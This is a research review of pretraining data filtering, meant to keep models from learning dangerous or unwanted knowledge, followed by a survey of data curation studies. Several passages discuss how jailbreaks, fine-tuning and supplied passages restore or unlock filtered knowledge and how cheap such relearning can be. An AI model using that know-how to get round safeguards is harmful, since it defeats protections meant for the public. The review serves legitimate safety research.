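Most developers leave dangerous text in the pre-training data and then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers get around refusals with carefully worded prompts, called jailbreaks. Another approach is unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge, but a short round of fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back. These weaknesses matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. If a model was never trained on the dangerous facts, an attacker has to teach it those facts.

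### How a filter decides what to remove

The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the forget domain, which the model should not learn, and the retain domain, which it should. They can be close neighbours, such as medicine and biology.
2. Label a sample of text as one or the other, usually with a large language model.
3. Train a small, fast classifier on the labels and use it to score the whole corpus.
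4. Choose a threshold and remove everything that scores above it.
5. Pre-train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered corpus, with the same number of tokens.
6. Test both models on both domains.

Two measures describe how good the filter is. Precision is the share of the removed text that really belonged to the forget domain. Recall is the share of the forget domain that the filter removed. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, of which 100 are medical, and a developer wants to remove medicine. The (invented) results for three thresholds might look like this:

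| Remove pages that score above | Medical pages removed | Useful pages removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57 | 3 | 95% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 152 | 39% | 98% |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 13 more medical pages but also removes another 137 useful ones. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). F1 is 0.71, 0.85 and 0.56 for the three rows. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a developer worried about weapons may accept a lower F1 for higher recall.

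Precision also depends on how rare the unwanted text is. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 99%. In a corpus where one document in 1,000 is harmful, it flags about ten harmless documents for every harmful one, so its precision is about 9%.

### Two filters for weapons-related text

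Two teams published experiments on weapons-related text in August 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came mostly from researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning the kind of knowledge that the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP-Bio tests, which is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

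The filter had two stages. A language model compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents, and the first stage kept every document in the corpus that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed at this stage. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then assessed the rest. Because the classifier processed so little of the corpus, it took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

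The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document that the list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it removed only 5.0%, because the classifier approved almost half of the documents that the list had caught. To keep the amount of science about the same, the team replaced the removed documents with more of the approved ones.

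Both filters greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target subject. On a version of WMDP-Bio that did not show the answer options together, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The team saw no overall loss on PIQA, HellaSwag, the non-biology subjects in MMLU, or a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

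*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes targeting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for removal. It gives the size of the models only as "medium". The researchers kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered corpus from a larger pool.

The team first compared several classifiers on test documents written by language models. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The team then combined the two in a two-step filter, but a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the harmful questions than an unfiltered model, the opposite of the intended effect. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.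 A developer therefore cannot choose a filter by its F1 score alone and has to train models on the filtered text to test it.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and lost 2.9 of them:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The study's headline 33% reduction is relative, not a fall of 33 percentage points. The unfiltered model also knew little about the subject, so the result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows a lot. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. When the team made the filter stricter, chemistry and biology scores were the first to fall.

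The effect was much smaller than in Deep Ignorance, perhaps because the filter removed less of the text. Chen and colleagues don't report the share removed, so it isn't possible to check.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Both teams removed whole documents, whereas Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and infectious diseases as medicine, but not psychology, public health or pregnancy.

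Medical text is scattered across the web. In the FineWeb-Edu corpus, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical. Filtering whole documents therefore removes about as much non-medical text as medical text, and still leaves medical sentences in pages about other subjects.

Large language models can easily label documents, but labels for single tokens are harder to get. To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated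 at least one, so it covered a phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter".

Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier on its labels. The classifier combines a model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security, depending on the words on either side. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89.

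The flagged medical tokens were filtered in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads these tokens as context for later words but is not trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medicine from reading them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

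Using models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the filtering threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same rise in loss on medical papers, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did.

They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much compute the filter had in effect wasted on medicine. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only C_b to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is:

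slowdown = C_f / C_b

For the largest models, document filtering slowed learning by a factor of about 30, and token removal by a factor of more than 7,000. The paper's appendix prints this slowdown ratio inverted.

These ratios are easier to interpret as model sizes. When the number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the reported range, so the exact figure may be partly an extrapolation.

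Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, because filtered models improved more slowly on medicine than unfiltered ones. Filtering also has to begin early. In runs with models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Loss is a slightly unfair test of loss masking, because masking directly stops the model from being trained to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

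The paper's main text reports no noticeable decline in other subjects, but the caption to the same results reports that token filtering caused a slight decline in biology and none in other sciences or the humanities. The caption is probably right, since it separates biology from the rest, and stricter filters raised the loss on non-medical text in other experiments. The caption also agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that performance declines first in the subjects closest to the removed one.

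The figures for free-form answers to common health questions also conflict. According to the main text, answers from models with token filtering were 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent. In the caption, they were up to 20 times less correct and 3 times less relevant and coherent. The drop is large in both cases. Document filtering had a weaker effect, and scores on general instructions hardly changed.

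The filtered models still answered medical questions. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer who removes a subject from the training data therefore still has to train the model to refuse questions about it.

Rathi and Radford tested whether it is harder to train a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

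Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which would also explain a weakness of the method. Small models trained with token filtering could separate medical from non-medical text about as well as models trained on unfiltered data, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted the model to discuss one of these subjects and refuse the other would have trouble teaching it the difference.

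### Why toxic text is different

Studies of filtering out toxic text were less encouraging. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. According to O'Brien and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) both found that, after safety training, models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggested that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like before it can learn to avoid it.

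O'Brien and colleagues think filtering can remove knowledge but not tendencies. A model needs no rare facts to insult someone. It learns the words from ordinary text, and a prompt can supply the rest, so a filter removes only examples that would have helped the model recognise an insult. Technical facts are precise and come from a small number of documents. Without those documents, the model cannot state the facts even if a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

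Rathi and Radford also offer a reason why it is easier to teach a model to refuse questions about a subject that is missing from its training data. A model that wasn't trained on medical text can detect medical questions by their unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences mostly use familiar words in a different way, so the model needs examples to judge their meaning.

Other evidence fits this distinction. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful use than unfiltered ones. In a test on 25,000 fine-tuning documents, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that removing the 10% that seemed most responsible for a behaviour worked no better than removing a random 10%, except when the behaviour was refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems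 to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

The distinction is still a hypothesis, because these studies used different models, corpora and attacks. The breadth of the filtered material may also matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review by many of the same researchers, notes that filtering niche scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards, although those topics are knowledge too. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model was poor at refusing, which shows that removing knowledge can also make a model harder to control.

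### Errors in the labels

No classifier catches every document on a subject, and a capable model might learn the subject from the few it misses. The earlier finding that models forget a fact when its appearances are too far apart suggests that a filter need not be perfect. But larger models can learn from fewer examples, so the missed documents may matter more as models grow.

Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels to measure how errors affect filtering. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. Their best classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens.

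A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting a very low threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much useful text too, but a large enough model can learn from the useful text that remains. In experiments, this brought models closer to knowing little about medicine and much about other subjects, though the strictest filters made them worse at everything for the same compute. Token classifiers were also less sensitive to rough labels. One trained on labels for whole documents was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for each token.

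The models in these tests were much weaker than the ones that supplied the labels, but a developer of a leading model has no stronger model to supply them. Rathi and Radford also accept that the trend with scale could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from a few passages that the filter missed. So far the trend has held for language models with up to a few billion parameters.

Results from commercial developers are harder to judge. Casper and colleagues cite a test that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They note that developers often don't publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another does not. Some developers have yet to target dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms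 to future models.

### Teaching the knowledge back

Filtering makes a capability harder to obtain, but anyone with the model's parameters and suitable data can train it back in. Its effectiveness therefore depends on how much harder it makes this.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training safeguards had resisted. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, but had no effect on the filtered models. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading unlearning method. For their largest models, restoring medical performance took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal.

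The advantage looks smaller when measured in money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute for one of the attacks in Deep Ignorance costs less than $100. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that predict missing parts of protein sequences instead of words. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

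The filter mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and this selectivity increased with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and this cost only about $80 in computing even for the largest model.

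O'Brien and colleagues reply that data may be a greater obstacle than compute. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This protection is weak for subjects where the removed data is public and easy to collect.

A developer can also slow relearning by combining filtering with training that suppresses the capability. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on a filtered corpus with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly. To match a model trained on unfiltered data, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one trained only on the filtered corpus. Stronger suppression raised the loss on other text, but this trade-off improved as models grew.

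Adding false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents to contain errors, then mixed the rewritten versions into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and the style of the answers.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using facts supplied by a user or a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tested worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. If attackers can find the passage themselves, the model may add little, though it could still help them to understand and apply it. O'Brien has since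 warned that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when it is insufficient on its own for open-weight models.

### Whether the tests measure real ability

The evidence on filtering out dangerous knowledge comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, and models can often guess the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge could therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing, which would make a filter look less effective than it is.

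To deal with this, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made the 1,076-question version mentioned above, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the others. The filtered models scored at chance only on this second version, so part of their remaining multiple-choice score probably came from guessing strategies.

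A low score on WMDP-Bio doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the benchmark tests only facts, and making a weapon would also take planning, practical skill and the use of tools. Rathi and Radford's health questions come closer to real use because the model had to write its own answers, and the effect of filtering on those answers was at least as clear. But medicine is a much larger field than weapons, and a filter for it removes far more text, so a narrower filter might not work as well.

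### Useful knowledge that is also dangerous

The biggest problem with filtering is that the same facts can be used for good or harm, as with virology, which both vaccine researchers and attackers need. A narrow filter may leave enough general biology for a capable model to infer what was removed, but a broad filter makes the model less useful to scientists. Casper and colleagues expect the problem to be especially hard in computer security, where attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

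The experiments are only partly reassuring. Chen and colleagues found a filtering threshold that did no significant harm to ordinary chemistry and biology, but it reduced an already small ability by only a third. Rathi and Radford removed far more, with a small loss in biology. Neither study tested advanced research, where a scientist would notice the gaps.

A developer could release two models, a filtered one for the public and a copy further trained on the removed text for approved users. Rathi and Radford expect this further training to be fairly cheap for the developer, who already has the data, and expensive for an attacker. For models that stay on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest the simpler arrangement of giving trusted users a filtered model with access to a restricted database.

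Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a newer method that the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, it can use everything it has learned to make predictions, but only the virology neurons change. Deleting those neurons after training removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. With four subjects that can each be kept or deleted, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

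GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, not how a version without virology would perform at real tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

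Better filters also make it easier to remove information for political reasons. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that keyword lists can remove particular historical events and that classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset can affect models whose developers don't know that anything is missing. Nothing technical limits these methods to information about weapons, so the only protection is for developers to publish what they remove.

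## When the gains from curation last and when they fade

Curated training text usually gives a model an advantage, but a model trained on uncurated text may catch up with enough training. Most of the experiments described so far stopped at a fixed number of tokens, so their results don't show whether the advantage would last with more training.

### A better result or only a faster one

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish two effects of curation. Advancement improves the best result a model could reach with unlimited data, while acceleration lets the model reach a given result with less data. For example, if an uncurated run needs 100 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.0 and a curated run needs 50 billion, curation has accelerated training. If both runs eventually level off at 2.8, there is no advancement, and the benefit of curation disappears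 with enough training.

The team argues that advancement requires a gap between the text the baseline trains on and the target, meaning the text or task on which the developer will judge the model. The available data must also be able to narrow that gap. The argument is short. Let L_train(θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on the baseline's training text, and L_target(θ) its loss on the target. With no gap, the two are equal for every θ. Unlimited training on the baseline text finds the parameters θ_base with the lowest possible L_train, and these must also have the lowest possible L_target:

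L_target(θ_base) ≤ L_target(θ_curated)

Curated training may lead to different parameters, θ_curated, but they can at best perform as well as those from uncurated training. This argument assumes unlimited fresh text and training that finds the true minimum, so it doesn't limit how much training time curation can save before reaching that minimum.

Wang and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly, using a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. The boundary that determines the training labels is at an angle φ to the one that determines the test labels. With unlimited examples, a model trained on all the data learns the training boundary and gets φ/180° of the test cases wrong. If a selection rule discards examples whose labels conflict with the test boundary, the model learns a boundary halfway between the two, which halves the error. At an angle of 36°, the error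 falls from 20% to 10% and stays there. When the boundaries coincided, no amount of selection beat training on all the data.

### Estimating the gap before curating

A developer can't observe the gap directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from losses. If the training text matches the target, the baseline model should predict both about equally well. For each part j of the target, they calculate:

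dⱼ(θ) = ŵⱼ·L_target,j(θ) − Σ wₖ·L_train,k(θ)

Here ŵⱼ is the weight of part j in the target, and wₖ is the share of training tokens from domain k. The sum covers the training domains that correspond to part j. The training loss is measured on text the model has already trained on, so overfitting also shows up as a gap.

Some text is harder to predict than other text for any model. To allow for this, the team repeats the calculation with a reference model, θ_ref, which did not train on the baseline's data, and subtracts the result:

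Δ = Σ |dⱼ(θ_base) − dⱼ(θ_ref)|

Suppose the target is a single set of chemistry questions. The baseline has a loss of 3.4 on the questions and 3.0 on its own training text, a difference of 0.4. The reference model's losses are 3.1 and 2.9, a difference of 0.2. Δ is then 0.2.

Δ is never exactly zero, even without a gap, so the team measures it in several runs where the target is held-out text of the same kind as the training text. They treat a new value as meaningful if it is more than three standard deviations above the average of those runs. In the mixture experiments, a tenth of the training run was enough to detect a gap.

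Δ can miss a gap, because two very different kinds of text can produce the same loss. It would also understate a real gap if the reference model shared the baseline's weakness. A large Δ means there is something to correct, but no choice of weights will help if the corpus has no text that resembles the target.

### Curation methods against simple baselines

The team tested five methods of choosing a mixture, including RegMix, against the simplest alternative, weighting every domain equally. They trained 160-million-parameter models on a corpus with seven domains: scientific preprints, books, code, StackExchange, Wikipedia, and two collections of web pages (C4 and CommonCrawl). In the no-gap setting, the target also weighted all seven equally. In another setting, they cut the corpus to 300 million tokens, so equal weights meant repeating the small domains many times. In the last setting, they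 held CommonCrawl out of training and made it the target. The table shows perplexity on the target (lower is better).

| Method | No gap (Δ = 0.076) | Scarce text (Δ = 0.649) | Held-out target (Δ = 0.468) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 19.71 | 28.60 | 49.19 |
| RegMix | 19.80 | 28.24 | 40.63 |
| DoGE | 20.17 | 27.62 | 40.67 |
| Skill-It | 19.68 | 27.38 | 41.08 |
| Aioli | 19.77 | 27.11 | 40.17 |
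| TANDEM | 19.66 | 26.02 | 40.24 |

With no gap, none of the methods clearly beat equal weights. RegMix was 3.5 points of perplexity ahead partway through training, but the lead disappeared by the end. Some large trade-offs don't show up in the averages. DoGE lowered perplexity on C4 from 49.67 to 42.42 but raised it on Wikipedia from 20.00 to 23.92. A developer who cared mostly about ordinary web pages would have gained a lot, but would also have had a different target, and therefore a gap.

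Every method helped when CommonCrawl was the target, mainly because C4 contains similar pages and the methods could give C4 more weight. When text was scarce, equal weights made the model overfit the small domains, and the other methods did better because they repeated those domains less. A simple cap on the number of passes, like the one in Olmix, might have achieved much of the same gain, but the team did not test one.

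To test selection, the team continued pre-training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. Training on the full pool of 5 billion tokens gave an average score of 17.21 on eight mathematics benchmarks, and training on a random 60% of it gave 16.38. When the target was more web pages of the same kind, the best selection method, BLADE, scored 17.54, a difference within the noise. When the target was a collection of mathematics problems with solutions, BLADE scored 31.31 and another method, RHO-1, scored 27.06. Three methods that ignore the target and choose examples by difficulty or cleanliness scored between 14.3 and 14.9, worse than random selection.

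The team also mixed the two targets in different proportions. As the share of problems and solutions grew, Δ rose from 0.016 to 0.158, and BLADE's gain over the full pool rose from 0.3 to 14.1 points. However, Δ predicts the size of the gain poorly across different settings. It was higher with scarce text than with the held-out target, but the best method lowered perplexity by 9% with scarce text and by 18% with the held-out target.

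These results support the distinction but are weak evidence that any gain is permanent. The listed settings imply that each mixture run covered only about 655 million tokens, or roughly four per parameter, which is very little. When the team repeated the mixture experiments with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, TANDEM's gain on the held-out target fell from 8.95 to 5.31. The team also developed TANDEM and BLADE itself, in earlier work. The no-gap result is more convincing because the team had no obvious interest in showing that its methods fail in that case.

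### When to discard good examples

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, studied a similar straight-line classifier and found that discarding data can help even without a gap. In their model, an imperfect labeller provides the training labels. Its quality, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between its boundary and the true one, and its error rate is arccos(ρ)/π. An angle of 36°, as in the earlier example, gives a ρ of about 0.81 and makes 20% of the labels wrong.

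In a comparison of small and large datasets with good and poor labels, keeping all the data was best in three of the four combinations. The exception was when data was plentiful and the labels were right, where it was best to keep only a small set of hard examples, the ones closest to the decision boundary. If a developer has plenty of data, an excellent selector and a fixed number of examples to keep, it is provably best to keep the hard ones when the labels are good and the easy ones when the labels are poor.

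This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' result that a model with correct labels does best on the full dataset, probably because the two teams trained their classifiers differently. Dohmatob and colleagues used squared error, which penalises the model even for easy examples that it places well on the correct side of the boundary, so removing those examples helps. Either way, the gain would count as acceleration, because a model trained on everything also learns the true boundary if it has correct labels and unlimited examples.

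An image recognition experiment followed the predicted pattern. Keeping easy examples worked better when the model that labelled and selected the images had trained on only 160,000 images, and keeping hard examples worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

Dohmatob and colleagues also use the theory to explain some puzzling results from fine-tuning on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen solutions scored 56.7%, while one fine-tuned on the full set of 59,000 scored 53.3%. On the hardest questions, however, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples scored 28.4% and one fine-tuned on a million scored 64.9%. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the starting model was already good at most questions and needed only refinement, but had to learn the hardest kind almost from scratch. The evidence for the first part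 of this explanation is thin, because the 2024 AIME has 30 questions and the two scores differ by one question. The theory also concerns labelled examples, so it applies to pre-training text only by analogy.

### What quality classifiers select

A quality classifier such as the DCLM filter learns to distinguish a small trusted dataset from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, used 350-million-parameter models and several trusted sets to test whether the pages such a classifier scores highest resemble the trusted set, as developers often assume. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. If the selected pages had also come to resemble the trusted set, the loss on that set should have fallen, but for most of the trusted sets it fell at first and then rose. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly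 filtered pages predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

The explanation is in the score. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where p_trusted(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding such a document in the trusted set and on the web. Suppose encyclopedia-style pages make up 10% of the trusted set and 5% of the web, while step-by-step explanations make up 1% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the web. The encyclopedia pages score 0.67 and the explanations 0.91. A strict filter therefore keeps only explanations, although encyclopedia pages are ten times as common in the trusted set. The classifier rewards text for being unlike the web as well as for being like the trusted set.

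To confirm this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted set into tenths by score. Stricter filtering sharply raised the loss on the lowest-scoring tenth and steadily lowered it on the highest-scoring tenth, which was also the most similar to the benchmark questions. That similarity explains why benchmark scores rose. CRISP, which draws text in the target's proportions, gave a lower loss on the trusted set than filtering did. Its accuracy was also higher when the trusted set was the benchmark itself, but lower when the trusted set was a general collection of instructions and answers.

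In the team's experiment, a stricter filter beat a looser one. The filtered text, which was the top 1% according to a second classifier, gave an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for the high-quality data it imitates, which was the top 20% of web pages according to a first classifier. The team reports that filtered text can beat high-quality data, but the result doesn't show that web pages can beat a hand-picked collection, because the experiment didn't test one.

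Nait Saada and colleagues propose another test of quality, in which text A is better than text B if a model trained on A predicts B more accurately than a model trained on B. This is possible only because training is imperfect and cleaner text can be easier to learn from. When the team scrambled the order of tokens in some documents, the less scrambled text usually passed the test. Text that a quality classifier had ranked highly did not pass. A classifier's score is therefore better understood as a measure of style and subject than of general usefulness, much as Wettig and colleagues' results suggested for FineWeb-Edu. In Wang and colleagues' terms, such a filter narrows the gap between the web and exam-style benchmarks but can widen the gap for other text.

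### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked how best to use a limited supply of text if computing power were not a concern. They took a random, uncleaned sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% | 189 million |
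| No pages with heavy repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Only pages with common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three rules and others) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

For each version, they trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the text as needed, and looked for the lowest loss. They averaged the loss over three datasets: C4, the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, and a collection of synthetic texts.

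With little compute, training on the raw text gave the worst results. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on the raw text than on any filtered version except DCLM-Baseline. To check whether DCLM-Baseline did worse only because it had just 14 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues enlarged it to 100 million, but the raw text still gave better results. Scores on PIQA, ARC-Easy and a test of social common sense were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

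The training needed for raw text to overtake the RefinedWeb version grows faster than the pool. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens of raw text, three passes over 2 billion, or ten passes over 10 billion to beat its best possible result on the RefinedWeb version. A pool 15 times as large took about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model never reached that point with the 10-billion-token pool. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes.

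The team then added junk to the 670-million-token pool, including new web pages with their words in random order. These shuffled pages made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but after about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with them than without them, even when they outnumbered the real text by two to one. With eight times as much shuffled text as real text, it had not caught up with the model trained without shuffled pages after 100 billion tokens. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" near "France", so a large model can learn something from it. The shuffled text did not help predict the first word of a document, where the model cannot tell which kind of page it is in. Strings of invented words, which contain no information, also harmed large models much less than small ones.

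Mohri and colleagues attribute the pattern to model capacity. They proved that if different kinds of data have clearly different inputs, a large enough simple linear network can learn all of them without interference, while a smaller one can learn only some of them. This fits the biographies experiment, in which small models did not store random facts.

They expect real harm from text that gives wrong answers to the questions a model will face. For a question with one right answer, their formula for the benefit of a filter, in bits, is:

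gain = −log₂(P + (1 − P)·F)

P is the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer. F is the fraction of wrong examples the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right ones it keeps. If half the examples are right, a filter that keeps 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones has an F of 1/3 and gains 0.58 bits. If 90% are right, the same filter gains only 0.10 bits. In that 90% case, a very strict filter that keeps 2% of the right examples and 3% of the wrong ones would make the model slightly worse.

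P seems to be high in Common Crawl, at least for textbook questions. The team searched it for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model classify the pages. Those supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one, though most pages did neither.

Finally, the team estimated how much compute it would take for training on all of Common Crawl, 240 trillion tokens in their version, to give better results than training on its RefinedWeb subset. Two extrapolation methods both gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pre-training runs. One method assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, which at that budget implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes over Common Crawl. The other assumed four passes, which implies about 170 trillion parameters. Common Crawl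 is also 24,000 times larger than the largest pool they tested. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to the compute needed, and developers who can't train at that scale still have good reason to filter.

### Repeating filtered text

A developer who runs out of filtered text can repeat it instead of loosening the filter. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb that the DCLM classifier rated best, with one pass over ten times as much RefinedWeb text. Models trained on the repeated text had better average scores on 22 tasks at several training budgets. The largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and was trained on 252 billion tokens.

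This result depended on increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero at each step and so discourages memorisation. With the usual setting, the largest model scored 48.9 after ten passes over the filtered text. Doubling the weight decay raised this to 52.3. A single pass over ten times as much text of the same quality gave 55.0, so repetition still lowered the score, but by less than using lower-quality text did.

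Documents also don't all have to be repeated equally often. Fang and colleagues found that when good text was plentiful, it worked best to use the highest-rated documents once each. When the supply was closer to the amount of text used in the training run, it was slightly better to repeat the best documents up to five times and weaker ones fewer times (41.2, compared with 40.4 for using each selected document equally often).

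*Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) tested curation in German, which has far less web text than English, by training 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. One pass over random web pages gave an average score of 34.35. Repeating a 28-billion-token selection of coherent, informative and educational pages 3.6 times gave 39.24, and the team reports that the advantage lasted beyond seven passes. But repetition also amplifies a filter's mistakes. A different filtered dataset, repeated 4.8 times, scored only 33.14, worse than random pages, which Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute to the weaker models used to judge its quality.

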